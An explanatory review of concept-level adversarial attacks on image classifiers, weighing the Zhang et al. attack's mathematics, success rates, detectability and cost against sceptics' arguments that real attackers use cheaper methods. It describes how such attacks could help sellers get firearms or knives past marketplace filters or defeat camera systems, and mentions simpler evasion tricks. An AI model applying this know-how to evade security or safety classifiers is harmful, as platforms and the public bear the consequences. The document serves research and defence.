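# Misuse risks of concept-level adversarial attacks on security-sensitive and safety-critical image classifiers

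## What concept-level attacks are and which classifiers they threaten

A concept-level adversarial attack produces an image that people recognise but an image classifier gets wrong. The attacker picks a subject, such as one particular dog or one model of knife, and generates new pictures of it from other viewpoints, in other poses and against other backgrounds, until the classifier misclassifies one. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) introduced the version that works on individual objects and animals. In their ethics statement, they warn that others could use it to evade security-sensitive classifiers or manipulate systems in safety-critical applications.

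### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set. The set may be the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard research collection of labelled photographs, or just "allowed" and "prohibited". Most image classifiers are neural networks whose last layer usually gives every label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. After the usual training, one can read a score as the probability of that label given the picture. The operator then acts on the top label, or on any score above some threshold. However, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that these systems often report high confidence on blatant errors.

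An adversarial example is an input built to make a classifier err. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. Someone then changes the pixels so slightly that the two pictures look identical, but the network returns a different label.

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and so does the formulation that most later work starts from. Let $x$ be the original image, $r$ the change to it, $f$ the classifier and $l$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

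$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in [0,1]^m,$$

that is, the smallest change that produces the label $l$ and still leaves a valid picture of $m$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The size $\|r\|_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, with every pixel value as one coordinate. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum instead: the size of the change, times a constant, plus a "loss" that is large when the network gives $l$ a low score. An attacker who has the network can compute how the loss responds to each pixel value, and so knows which way to push all of them at once.

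The attack worked on every network tested. It altered pictures so that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. Random noise does far less damage because it mostly misses the rare inputs that cause these errors, which a search can find. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a network right 51% of the time, while optimised changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

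### Dropping the limit on distance

The formula uses distance as a stand-in for meaning, since a picture of a panda that has barely changed still shows a panda. In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker may change the image by at most a set amount $\epsilon$, under some measure of size (a "norm"). The measure can be the straight-line distance above, the largest change to any one pixel value, or the number of values changed. Such limits make attacks easy to compare, and much of the research on defences assumes them.

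Real attackers don't have to stay within a norm bound. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image $x$ with $o(x) \neq f(x)$, where $o(x)$ is the label that people would give it. The image can be arbitrarily far from any existing photograph, so the definition covers every norm-bounded example and many images that no norm-bounded attack could reach. In the paper's example, a vandal could put stickers on a stop sign, or could replace it with a new one, made to fool the classifier, in a different font and a smaller size, that drivers would still read as a stop sign.

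This freedom means that somebody has to check the meaning of each image. Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five paid annotators and took the majority's label as the truth. Every success rate for an unrestricted attack depends on some judgement of this kind, and a lenient judge makes the attack look more successful than it is.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

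A targeted attack must make the classifier output one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Targeted attacks are much harder on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels. But a criminal often needs only an untargeted attack. For example, a photograph of a banned knife can pass a filter whether the filter labels it a spoon or a fountain pen.

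The attacker's access to the victim model (the classifier under attack) matters at least as much. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and at most see its outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They might, for instance, know a network's design but not its learned parameters. White-box access is a very strong assumption, and NIST says the main reason to study it is to test systems against the worst case.

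Black-box attackers have two main routes. In a query attack, they submit images and use the classifier's outputs to improve the next attempt. This is easier if the service returns scores rather than only the final label, but in both cases the main difficulty is keeping the number of queries down. In a transfer attack, they build the image against a different model that they can fully inspect and hope that the target model makes the same mistake.

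Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one model sometimes fool others. They trained six models on the same digits and, for each model, made examples that fooled it every time. Those examples caused errors in the other five models at rates from 2% to 87%. Because the rates vary so widely, an attack's white-box success rate is a poor guide to how well it will work against a model the attacker has never seen.

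### Three levels of concept

Zhang and colleagues use "concept" to refer to a single image, one individual, or a whole class. Their example of an individual is a corgi puppy with long ears and a lighter left cheek.

Suppose the puppy's owner photographs it sitting on a lawn, facing the camera, and the next day photographs it from the left, lying on the kitchen floor. Nearly every pixel value differs between the two pictures, but the ears, markings and build are the same, and the owner would readily recognize the same dog in both. An attacker who works from a single image has the lawn photograph and can only retouch it. An attacker who works at the level of the individual can also use the kitchen photograph or any other picture of this puppy, including synthetic ones. At the level of the class, the attacker can use a picture of any corgi, young or old.

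Szegedy and colleagues remarked in passing that views of one object from different sides can be relatively far apart in pixel space yet share a label. Concept-level attacks exploit this by changing many pixels while still showing the same object. Zhang and colleagues replace the single original image with a concept distribution, which is a probability distribution over images of the same thing. They then judge an image's closeness to the original by how likely it is under that distribution.

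What counts as the same individual is partly a matter of judgement, and Zhang and colleagues call the notion subjective. In their user study, five annotators voted on whether two pictures showed the "same item". The instructions told them to accept extra or missing accessories and to reject a badly distorted shape or a colour difference that hindered recognition. This test is reasonable for a toy or a sneaker but weaker for an animal, because a stranger comparing two photographs of corgis will accept pairs that the owner would not.

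The distinction between an individual and a class predates concept-level attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separated attackers who must preserve particular content (a picture of a given person must still clearly show that person) from attackers who need only some content of a kind (any picture of a cat will do). They noted that work on spam had already distinguished getting one particular message past a filter from getting any message past it.

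"Concept attack" can also mean an attack on a model that first predicts human-named attributes, such as "curved beak", and then derives the label from them. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) and Sridhar's *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) examine this separate topic.

### Who wants the error and who bears it

A security-sensitive classifier enforces a rule that somebody has a motive to evade. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a second-hand marketplace that screens uploaded pictures for firearms, knives and protected animals. A seller of these wants the classifier to miss them, which harms the platform and the public. The seller also has a reason to keep the specific item recognizable, and not just its class, because buyers want to see exactly what is on offer, but the background doesn't matter.

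Gilmer and colleagues describe other attackers in a similar position. One streams a pay-per-view boxing match without permission and must get past an automated copyright filter. The viewers are on the streamer's side and tolerate odd cropping. Another posts compromising pictures of someone on social media. The person pictured must stay recognisable and is also the one harmed. Neither attacker gains anything from making the changes invisible, as long as the content survives.

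A safety-critical classifier is one whose errors can injure or kill. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car whose vision system confidently reports that no person is ahead when there is one. Nobody wants that error in normal use, and passengers and pedestrians bear the harm. An attacker would have to be a saboteur, and saboteurs are rarer than sellers of banned goods. The attacker also can't upload an image file, as a seller can to a marketplace, because the car takes its own pictures. They have to change something in the street, and the effect has to survive whatever angle and light the camera captures it in.

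Some classifiers are both security-sensitive and safety-critical. Attackers have strong reason to want a military recognition system or a weapons scanner at an entrance to fail, and people may die when one does.

### From pixels to individuals

Attacks on classifiers predate neural networks' success with images; NIST traces adversarial examples against simple spam filters to 2004. Research on image attacks grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues presented their results in 2014. That December, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy took the results as a sign that even classifiers with excellent test scores do not learn the true concepts behind the labels. They also presented a much faster attack that needs only one search step. For several years afterwards, most work focused on small perturbations and defences against them.

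Three 2018 papers challenged this. In May, Song and colleagues used a generative model, a network that produces new images, to make digits and faces. They tested the digits on a classifier with a mathematical certificate, which guaranteed that changes below a set size could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. Annotators placed 88.8% of the new images that fooled it in the intended class. Song and colleagues noted that the certificate still held, since it covered a different threat. In July, Gilmer and colleagues argued that research on defences had mostly studied games with no link to any specific security concern. In September, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which defenders had to tell birds from bicycles and attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously found unambiguous. A defending model could decline to answer, but it would lose if it made a single confident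 mistake.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) applied the idea to ImageNet, on the premise that real attackers may make large, visible changes. *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks* (Schneider and Apruzzese, 2022) used a term close to "concept-level attacks" for a narrower method that shifts one existing image towards another by altering activations in a network's upper layers.

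Until 2025, no attack worked at the level of an individual object or animal. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced one, and the machine-learning conference ICLR included the paper in its 2026 programme. The paper compares the attack with fifteen earlier unrestricted ones. Eleven start from a single image, three work with a class and one can do either, but none can preserve a particular dog while changing everything around it. The new attack became possible because better image generators can learn one object from a small set of pictures.

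### Three views of the danger

Zhang and colleagues regard concept-level attacks as the future of adversarial attacks and a new problem for AI security. Sceptics, following Gilmer and colleagues, answer that people with a real motive to fool a classifier have simpler ways to do it. Others are less interested in the attacker, because a classifier that fails on an unusual view of a familiar object can also fail by accident. Brown and colleagues already wanted protection against both attacks and accidental failures.

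These views differ on four questions. Does the attack work without access to the victim model's internals? Does it work against deployed systems, and how serious would an error there be? Can defenders stop it without making their classifiers much less accurate on ordinary images? And should those who discover such an attack publish the code, or first warn the people who run the classifiers?

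## The case that the danger is new and serious

Most defences against adversarial examples assume that the attacker slightly alters an existing picture. The concern is that attackers can now instead generate a new, realistic picture of a particular object, steer it towards whichever label they want and discard the attempts that fail. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the classifier returned the chosen wrong label 97.82% of the time, and annotators nearly always agreed that the picture still showed the same object. A classifier hardened against small changes did little better. The attack runs on a single chip, and it should become more effective as image generators improve.

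These results assume white-box access, and the images transferred poorly to other classifiers. With that access, the attack is very effective, partly because of its mathematics.

### Adversarial images as random samples

The starting point is the sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimised: the size of the change, plus a constant times the classifier's loss for the wanted label. Minimising it gives one best image. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, drew images at random instead, with a higher probability for images that make the sum small. Let $x_{\text{ori}}$ be the original image, $y_{\text{tar}}$ the wanted label, $D$ the distance between two images, $f$ the loss and $c$ a constant. The probability of drawing an image $x$ is then proportional to $\exp(-D(x_{\text{ori}},x) - c\,f(x,y_{\text{tar}}))$. The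 exponential of a sum is a product, so

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{tar}}) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\exp(-c\,f(x,y_{\text{tar}}))}_{\text{victim distribution } p_{\text{vic}}} \times \underbrace{\exp(-D(x_{\text{ori}},x))}_{\text{distance distribution } p_{\text{dis}}}.$$

The victim distribution assigns high probability to images that the classifier confidently gives the label the attacker wants, and the distance distribution does the same for images close to the original. Their product is high only where both are reasonably high, so a sample from it tends to fool the classifier while still looking right to a person.

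If $D$ is the squared straight-line distance, the distance distribution is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the original image, and the attack is a traditional one in new notation. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik instead took the distance distribution from a generative model. For handwritten digits, they trained the model on shifted, rotated and distorted copies of one digit. For photographs, they took a model already trained on many pictures and tuned it further on a single one. Any picture to which the resulting model gives a high probability counts as close to the original, however many pixels differ. Against a digit classifier trained to resist small changes, this attack had a 100% success rate after they discarded the failures, compared with 25% to 30% for three earlier attacks. Annotators still read the original digit in 92.6% of the images.

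Zhang and colleagues changed one symbol in this equation. In place of the single image $x_{\text{ori}}$ they put a concept $\mathcal{C}_{\text{ori}}$, which in their experiments is a set of pictures of the same object:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid \mathcal{C}_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{tar}}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid \mathcal{C}_{\text{ori}}).$$

If the set contains only one picture, this attack is the same as the 2023 attack. It draws samples with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the attack also nudges the half-formed picture in the direction that lowers the classifier's loss for the label the attacker wants. Finding that direction requires access to the classifier's internals, so this is a white-box attack.

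A set of pictures should work better than one because it can overlap more with the images that the classifier assigns to the target label. A classifier that has learned roughly what pandas look like is most confident in the label "panda" when a picture has panda-like features. Its victim distribution for "panda" therefore lies mostly over such pictures, and a distance distribution around one photograph of a corgi hardly overlaps with it. Samples from this small overlap are often poor, because staying close to the photograph is nearly incompatible with being classified as a panda. On digits, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik found that simple distance-based attacks produced images with visible traces of both the original digit and the target. A distribution that covers the corgi from every side and in many places is broader, and may include a view that the classifier already partly mistakes for something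 else.

### Why widening should help

Zhang and colleagues make this argument precise with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim p}\big[\log p(X) - \log q(X)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p}$ means the average over samples from $p$. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if $p$ often produces samples that have very low probability under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number.

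Their Theorem 1 concerns distributions of the form

$$q(x) = \frac{\exp(-\beta D(x,\mu))}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $\mu$ is the centre, $D$ is a distance and $Z(\beta)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets the width: the smaller it is, the more spread out $q$ becomes. Write $\mathbb{E}_p[D]$ and $\mathbb{E}_q[D]$ for the average distance from $\mu$ of samples from $p$ and from $q$. The theorem is that $KL(p\,\|\,q)$ grows with $\beta$ if

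$$\mathbb{E}_q[D] < \mathbb{E}_p[D].$$

Widening the distance distribution $q$ brings it closer to the victim distribution $p$, as long as samples from $p$ lie further from the centre, on average, than samples from $q$.

To prove this, we write out $\log q$, which gives $KL(p\,\|\,q) = \text{constant} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[D] + \log Z(\beta)$. The derivative of $\log Z(\beta)$ with respect to $\beta$ is $-\mathbb{E}_q[D]$, so the derivative of the KL divergence is $\mathbb{E}_p[D] - \mathbb{E}_q[D]$, which is positive exactly when the condition holds.

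An example on a line shows the size of the effect. Suppose the original image sits at 0 and the classifier is most confident of the wrong label around 4. Let the victim distribution be $N(4,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, and let the distance distribution be $N(0,s^2)$, so that $s$ is its width. Then

$$KL(\text{victim}\,\|\,\text{distance}) = \ln s + \frac{17}{2s^2} - \frac12.$$

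The 17 is the average squared distance of the victim's samples from 0, which is $4^2+1$. For samples from the distance distribution, the same average is $s^2$, so the theorem's condition becomes $s^2 < 17$. Widening from $s=1$ to $s=3$ cuts the divergence from 8 to about 1.54. The divergence is lowest, at about 1.42, when $s^2=17$, and it rises with further widening. Zhang and colleagues argue that their condition always holds, because a distance distribution concentrates around its centre by design. This is reasonable for a narrow distribution, but widening it brings $s^2$ closer to 17, where the condition fails.

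| Width $s$ | KL(victim ‖ distance) | KL(distance ‖ victim) | Average attack sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32.8 | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| $\sqrt{17}\approx 4.12$ | 1.42 | 14.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 55.2 | 4.0 |

The last column gives the mean of the product distribution, $4s^2/(s^2+1)$, which is where the attack's images fall on average. At $s=1$ the mean is 2, two standard deviations from the centre of either distribution, so an image there is an unlikely picture of the object and an unconvincing example of the wrong label. At $s=3$ the mean is 3.6, which is 1.2 standard deviations from the object's centre and 0.4 from the victim's. The wider distribution therefore gives images that are more likely as pictures of the object and more convincing as examples of the wrong label.

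The theorem covers a narrower case than the attack, though. It holds $D$ and $\mu$ fixed and changes only the width, whereas tuning a generator on thirty pictures instead of one changes all three. Lowering $\beta$ also spreads the distribution in every direction, including towards other dogs and towards noise, but a useful concept distribution has to spread only in directions that keep the same dog. The theorem can't guarantee that, so the result depends on how well the generator has learned the object.

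### A gap between the theorem and the measurements

Zhang and colleagues then checked on real images whether the concept distribution is closer to the victim distribution than a single-image distribution is. They measured $KL(\text{distance}\,\|\,\text{victim})$, the opposite direction from the theorem. This direction is more practical because it needs only samples from the generator, and the victim distribution's unknown normalising constant cancels in a comparison of two generators. Their Theorem 2 gives the formula for that comparison. For each object, they tuned one generator on the whole image set and another on a single picture, then averaged the difference in KL divergence over 30 wrong labels. The average favoured the concept for all 26 objects, by about 219 to 12,402.

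Theorem 1 doesn't explain this result. In the example on a line, the measured divergence is

$$KL(\text{distance}\,\|\,\text{victim}) = \tfrac12\left(s^2 + 15 - \ln s^2\right),$$

which rises from 8 at $s=1$ to about 10.9 at $s=3$, just where the theorem's divergence falls steeply. The opposite divergence penalises a distance distribution for putting probability where the victim distribution has little, and widening usually makes that worse. It falls only as long as the distance distribution is narrower than the victim distribution, which in the example means $s<1$. A generator tuned on one photograph may well be that narrow, and the concept's centre may also lie nearer to the victim distribution. Either could account for the measurements, but Zhang and colleagues don't argue for either.

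The measurements have two other weaknesses. First, for four of the 26 objects, the reported spread across labels is larger than the average; one result is −326 ± 2,812. If these spreads are standard deviations, the single-image generator was probably closer for some labels. Second, Zhang and colleagues correct the estimates by subtracting the log-probability that the original, untuned generator gives each image, to remove features that all images share. This leaves the true difference unchanged only if the average log-probability subtracted is the same for both tuned generators, and they concede that this may not hold exactly. If it doesn't, the corrected figure measures closeness to the victim distribution reweighted towards images to which the untuned generator gives high probability. That comparison may be more relevant, but neither theorem uses it.

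I don't think this sinks the underlying idea.

The attacker needs the product of the two distributions to be large, and in the example the area under that product grows about elevenfold between $s=1$ and $s=3$. But only the attack's success rates can provide evidence that a concept works better than a single image.

### Success against models the attacker can inspect

The 26 objects came from DreamBooth, a public collection with a few photographs each of pets, toys and household items. Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to add 30 synthetic pictures of each object in new poses and places. They paired every object with 30 randomly chosen ImageNet labels, such as goldfish, ambulance and pizza, and used each attack to make one image per pair, or 780 images per attack. An attack succeeded only if the classifier ranked the chosen label first. They mainly attacked ResNet-50, a widely used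 ImageNet network. They repeated the test on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose training included adversarial examples with small changes.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Judged the same item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCF (recolours one picture) | 1.15% | 0.90% | 18.6% |
| ACA (alters one picture with a diffusion model) | 6.03% | 5.13% | 28.1% |
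| DiffAttack (alters one picture with a diffusion model) | 84.23% | 81.79% | 75.8% |
| Single-image version of the new attack | 59.23% | 61.28% | 80.4% |
| Concept-level attack, conservative selection | 97.82% | 94.23% | 96.5% |
| Concept-level attack, aggressive selection | 97.82% | 94.23% | 88.1% |

The last column comes from the user study, which covered only the ResNet-50 images. "Selection" refers to how Zhang and colleagues chose one of ten candidate images for each pair at the end of the attack. They kept the one for which the wanted label ranked highest. When several candidates tied, the conservative rule took the one with the lowest score for that label, and the aggressive rule took the one with the highest. Images chosen by either rule fool the victim classifier equally often, but people recognise the object less reliably in those chosen by the aggressive rule.

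Choosing the best of ten candidates makes any attack look stronger, so the single-candidate results matter. With one candidate per pair, the concept-level attack succeeded 81.41% of the time and the single-image version 26.03%. Both use the same method and differ mainly in the images used to build the distance distribution, so this gap is the clearest evidence that using a concept instead of a single image helps the attack.

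The lead over DiffAttack is less clear-cut. The settings that Zhang and colleagues list for DiffAttack don't include choosing among ten candidates, and 81.41% is slightly below DiffAttack's 84.23%. However, DiffAttack often damaged the object, for instance by erasing a chow chow's forelegs or removing the yellow line from a sneaker. An attacker needs an image that both fools the classifier and shows the right object. The table implies that at least 94% of the conservatively selected images do both, compared with at most 76% of DiffAttack's. A real attacker with white-box access can also discard failures, just as a researcher can.

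Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points. This is consistent with the argument for alarm, because such training prepares a classifier for small changes to known images, not for new images. The attack also succeeded 97.31% of the time against MobileNet v2, a small network, and 94.74% of the time against the more recent ConvNeXt. Its lowest success rate was 85.51%, against ViT-Base, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

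These rates may depend on how the attack is tested. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran the single-image version against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 of their own choosing. It produced a wrong label of any kind for only 8.13% of photographs, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 61.28% for the harder task of producing one chosen label. Fazlija and colleagues used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues used objects such as a monster toy, which has no ImageNet category of its own, and a classifier may be easier to steer when none of its labels is correct. Zhang and colleagues also kept the best of ten candidates. Fazlija and colleagues didn't test the concept-level attack, so its 94% rate might not fall as far under their conditions. However, that rate was measured under Zhang and colleagues' rules on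 only 26 objects, none of them a weapon or a human face.

### Whether people would notice

GenAI Hub, the British research programme that supported the work, claims in its announcement *Hub researchers use concept-based attack to stress test AI safety* that each image looks to a person like "a perfectly normal, high-quality photograph", while the AI makes a "confident, catastrophic misclassification". In the paper, Zhang and colleagues call the adversarial noise exceedingly difficult to detect.

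Their user study doesn't test this, because annotators judged only whether two pictures showed the same item. Someone can answer "yes" and still think one of the pictures looks generated. "Confident" doesn't fit the best-recognised images either, since the conservative rule picks candidates that only just fool the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the images with seven automatic measures of picture quality. The concept-level images scored better than those of every other attack on all seven, and better than the original photographs on two. This is encouraging for an attacker, but automatic scores don't always match human judgment. In the same experiments, NCF's images scored closest to the originals on a standard automatic measure of similarity, although annotators accepted fewer than a fifth of them as the same item. Fazlija and colleagues found the same problem with other measures.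 NCF came first among six attacks in their combined automatic ranking, but people found its images the least convincing.

Researchers have twice tested whether people can spot images altered by the single-image version of the attack. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik showed annotators an original photograph beside its adversarial version and asked which one a computer had modified. If people couldn't tell, they would pick the wrong one about half the time. The annotators picked the wrong one for 31.2% of pairs at the attack's weakest setting and 25.4% at its strongest, compared with 2.6% to 16.9% for four recolouring attacks. The attack was much harder to spot than recolouring, but people could still usually identify the altered picture, and more easily as the attack got stronger.

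In a larger test, Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people, screened for colour vision and comprehension, each rate 50 real and 50 adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). To pass, an attack's images had to average within 0.2 points of the real ones. All six attacks failed, including NCF, ACA and DiffAttack. The single-image version came closest, averaging −0.52 against 0.59 for real photographs. It also made people less sure about the real photographs, which scored around 0.9 to 1.0 in the tests of most other attacks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, did worse than people on the single-image version, flagging only 29% of its images.

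Concept-level images could do better than this, because viewers have no original to compare them with and the generator doesn't have to distort a fixed scene. They could also do worse, because the generator has to invent the whole picture. So far, the evidence supports the claim that people recognise the object, but not the claim that they suspect nothing. Settling the question would be cheap, since Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing one attack with their method at about £215.

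### What the attack costs

Zhang and colleagues ran everything on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip that cloud companies rent out by the hour. For each object, generating the extra pictures takes about 20 minutes and tuning the diffusion model takes about 8 hours. Each image then takes 75 seconds. If that is the time for one candidate, choosing the best of ten takes about twelve and a half minutes. DiffAttack takes 12 seconds per image and needs no preparation.

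The concept-level attack is therefore slow by research standards, but the time is a small obstacle for anyone with money at stake. The 8 hours of tuning are needed only once per object. After that, an attacker can make many different pictures of it, so blocking one does little to stop the next. Zhang and colleagues think the tuning time could come down somewhat. They chose a 2021 diffusion model design because it suited their mathematics rather than because it made the best pictures. An attacker with a newer generator might get better images, though these experiments have not shown that.

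Besides money, the attacker needs pictures of the object, the skill to tune a generator, and a copy of the classifier or something very close to it. For a private moderation system, the copy may be the hardest of these to get.

### The misuse its discoverers describe

Zhang and colleagues warn about misuse in general and describe two scenarios. In the first, a marketplace seller might want to advertise a particular model of firearm. The attack closely fits this seller's needs. The seller can use any label that gets the listing through, which is easier to achieve than the targeted misclassification in the experiments.

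It hardly matters in this case whether the picture looks generated, since the buyers are on the seller's side. Human review of the listing matters more, because the better the image preserves the firearm, the more certain a moderator is to recognise and remove it. So the attack helps the seller only where the classifier makes the final decision or selects which listings a moderator sees. Zhang and colleagues have in mind basic classifiers that do a first round of filtering, and they advise platforms to run several detection systems.

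In the second scenario, somebody wears a printed pattern that makes a camera system fail. Earlier patterns of this kind tend to look strange and attract attention. Zhang and colleagues propose using a logo or cartoon character as the concept and varying its pose or background until the print works, so that it passes for an ordinary T-shirt. Detectability matters in this scenario because the wearer has to get past people who might become suspicious. The scenario also differs from the experiments because the wearer wants the system to make a mistake about the person, not about the cartoon character, which the attack preserves. The print also has to work on moving cloth, at different distances and in different light. Zhang and colleagues tested only digital images, so this scenario is still a conjecture.

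Their practical advice also suggests that the attack gets harder when an attacker can vary only a little about the picture, because the distance distribution stays narrow and the overlap may be too small. A seller can photograph a knife anywhere, but someone submitting a passport-style photograph has to face the camera in front of a plain background, which removes most of the freedom that makes the concept-level attack stronger than its single-image version.

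## The case that real attackers have easier methods

Someone who wants to get a photograph of a banned knife past a marketplace filter can blur it in a few seconds. The concept-level attack would take them a working day on a data-centre chip and require a copy of the classifier. If the blurred photograph gets through, they have no reason to try anything harder, and sceptics argue that something this simple will usually work.

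### The cheapest method that works

Gilmer and colleagues examined the attack scenarios that researchers most often cite and thought that, in most of them, an attacker would choose methods that need no machine learning over an adversarial image. A saboteur who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle, while a subtly altered sign may fail under some of these conditions. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines gains little from a number plate that software misreads, because a person then checks the photograph and can read the plate. An impostor at a guarded checkpoint is better off with a good mask, which also fools the guard, than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

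In the stop sign example, the concept-level attack takes more effort than other methods. The number plate, checkpoint and marketplace seller examples show a different problem, which is that the attack fails wherever a person checks the result.

Gilmer and colleagues were mainly criticising research on norm-bounded attacks. They looked for a real product or service where the attacker would need a change too small to see, and found no convincing example. This criticism doesn't apply to concept-level attacks, which follow the same rules as the boxing pirate scenario that Gilmer and colleagues consider realistic. Their remaining objection to a concept-level attack is the effort it takes compared with the alternatives.

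Some of the alternatives take almost no effort. In what Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Suppose a filter misses 5% of ordinary knife photographs and its errors are independent. A seller who uploads 20 photographs then has a 64% chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of getting at least one through. The real chance would be lower, since pictures of one knife tend to succeed or fail together. But people with no apparent expertise do find errors this way. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app for recognizing hot dogs, posted pictures on Twitter that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Gilmer and colleagues also drew randomly angled lines across handwritten digits and tested the altered images on the best-defended digit classifier of the time, which made an error after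 a median of six tries.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make a general economic argument that real attackers choose the cheapest strategy that reaches their objective, and that real defenders prioritise the most likely threats. The title refers to the gradients that most white-box attackers compute to decide how to change each pixel. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

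A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a working detector of phishing sites, which imitate trusted web pages to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that the field has known about for decades.

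Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the query count left out people's time, which a real attacker would care about. Of 88 papers they reviewed on attacks and defences, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human labour. Zhang and colleagues likewise measure the effort of the concept-level attack only in computing time.

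A real attacker also has to beat a whole system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers stop large-scale attacks, including repeated querying, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict isn't instant, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from a failed attempt. After evaluating a widely deployed product, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues similarly concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that most research studies a neural network on its own and neglects the system around it.

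### When a hardened model pays for itself

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) considers whether a company should defend itself with a robust model, meaning one that adversarial examples don't easily fool. Such a model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training it can take a hundred to a thousand times as much computation.

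To see when this is worth it, let $A$ be the normal model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the fraction of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. Leaving training costs aside, the two models are equally good when

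$$\underbrace{c_n(1-p)\,z}_{\text{extra ordinary errors}} \;=\; \underbrace{c_a\,p\,(A-z)}_{\text{harm from attacks avoided}}.$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to $z = Ap$. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build a robust model, especially once training costs are included.

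They acknowledge that the costs may be far from equal. An ordinary borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. The same equation shows how much this matters. For a model with 95% accuracy, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting, in percentage points, is:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack errors cost the same | Cost 10 times as much | Cost 100 times as much |
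| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

The model therefore supports the sceptics for a shop's product tagger, where a wrong label does little harm whoever caused it, but not for a weapons scanner, where a deliberately caused miss could be a hundred times worse than an ordinary one. The model also assumes that the defence works. Adversarial training barely reduced the concept-level attack's success, and with a defence that weak, the right-hand side of the equation is close to zero, however much an attack costs.

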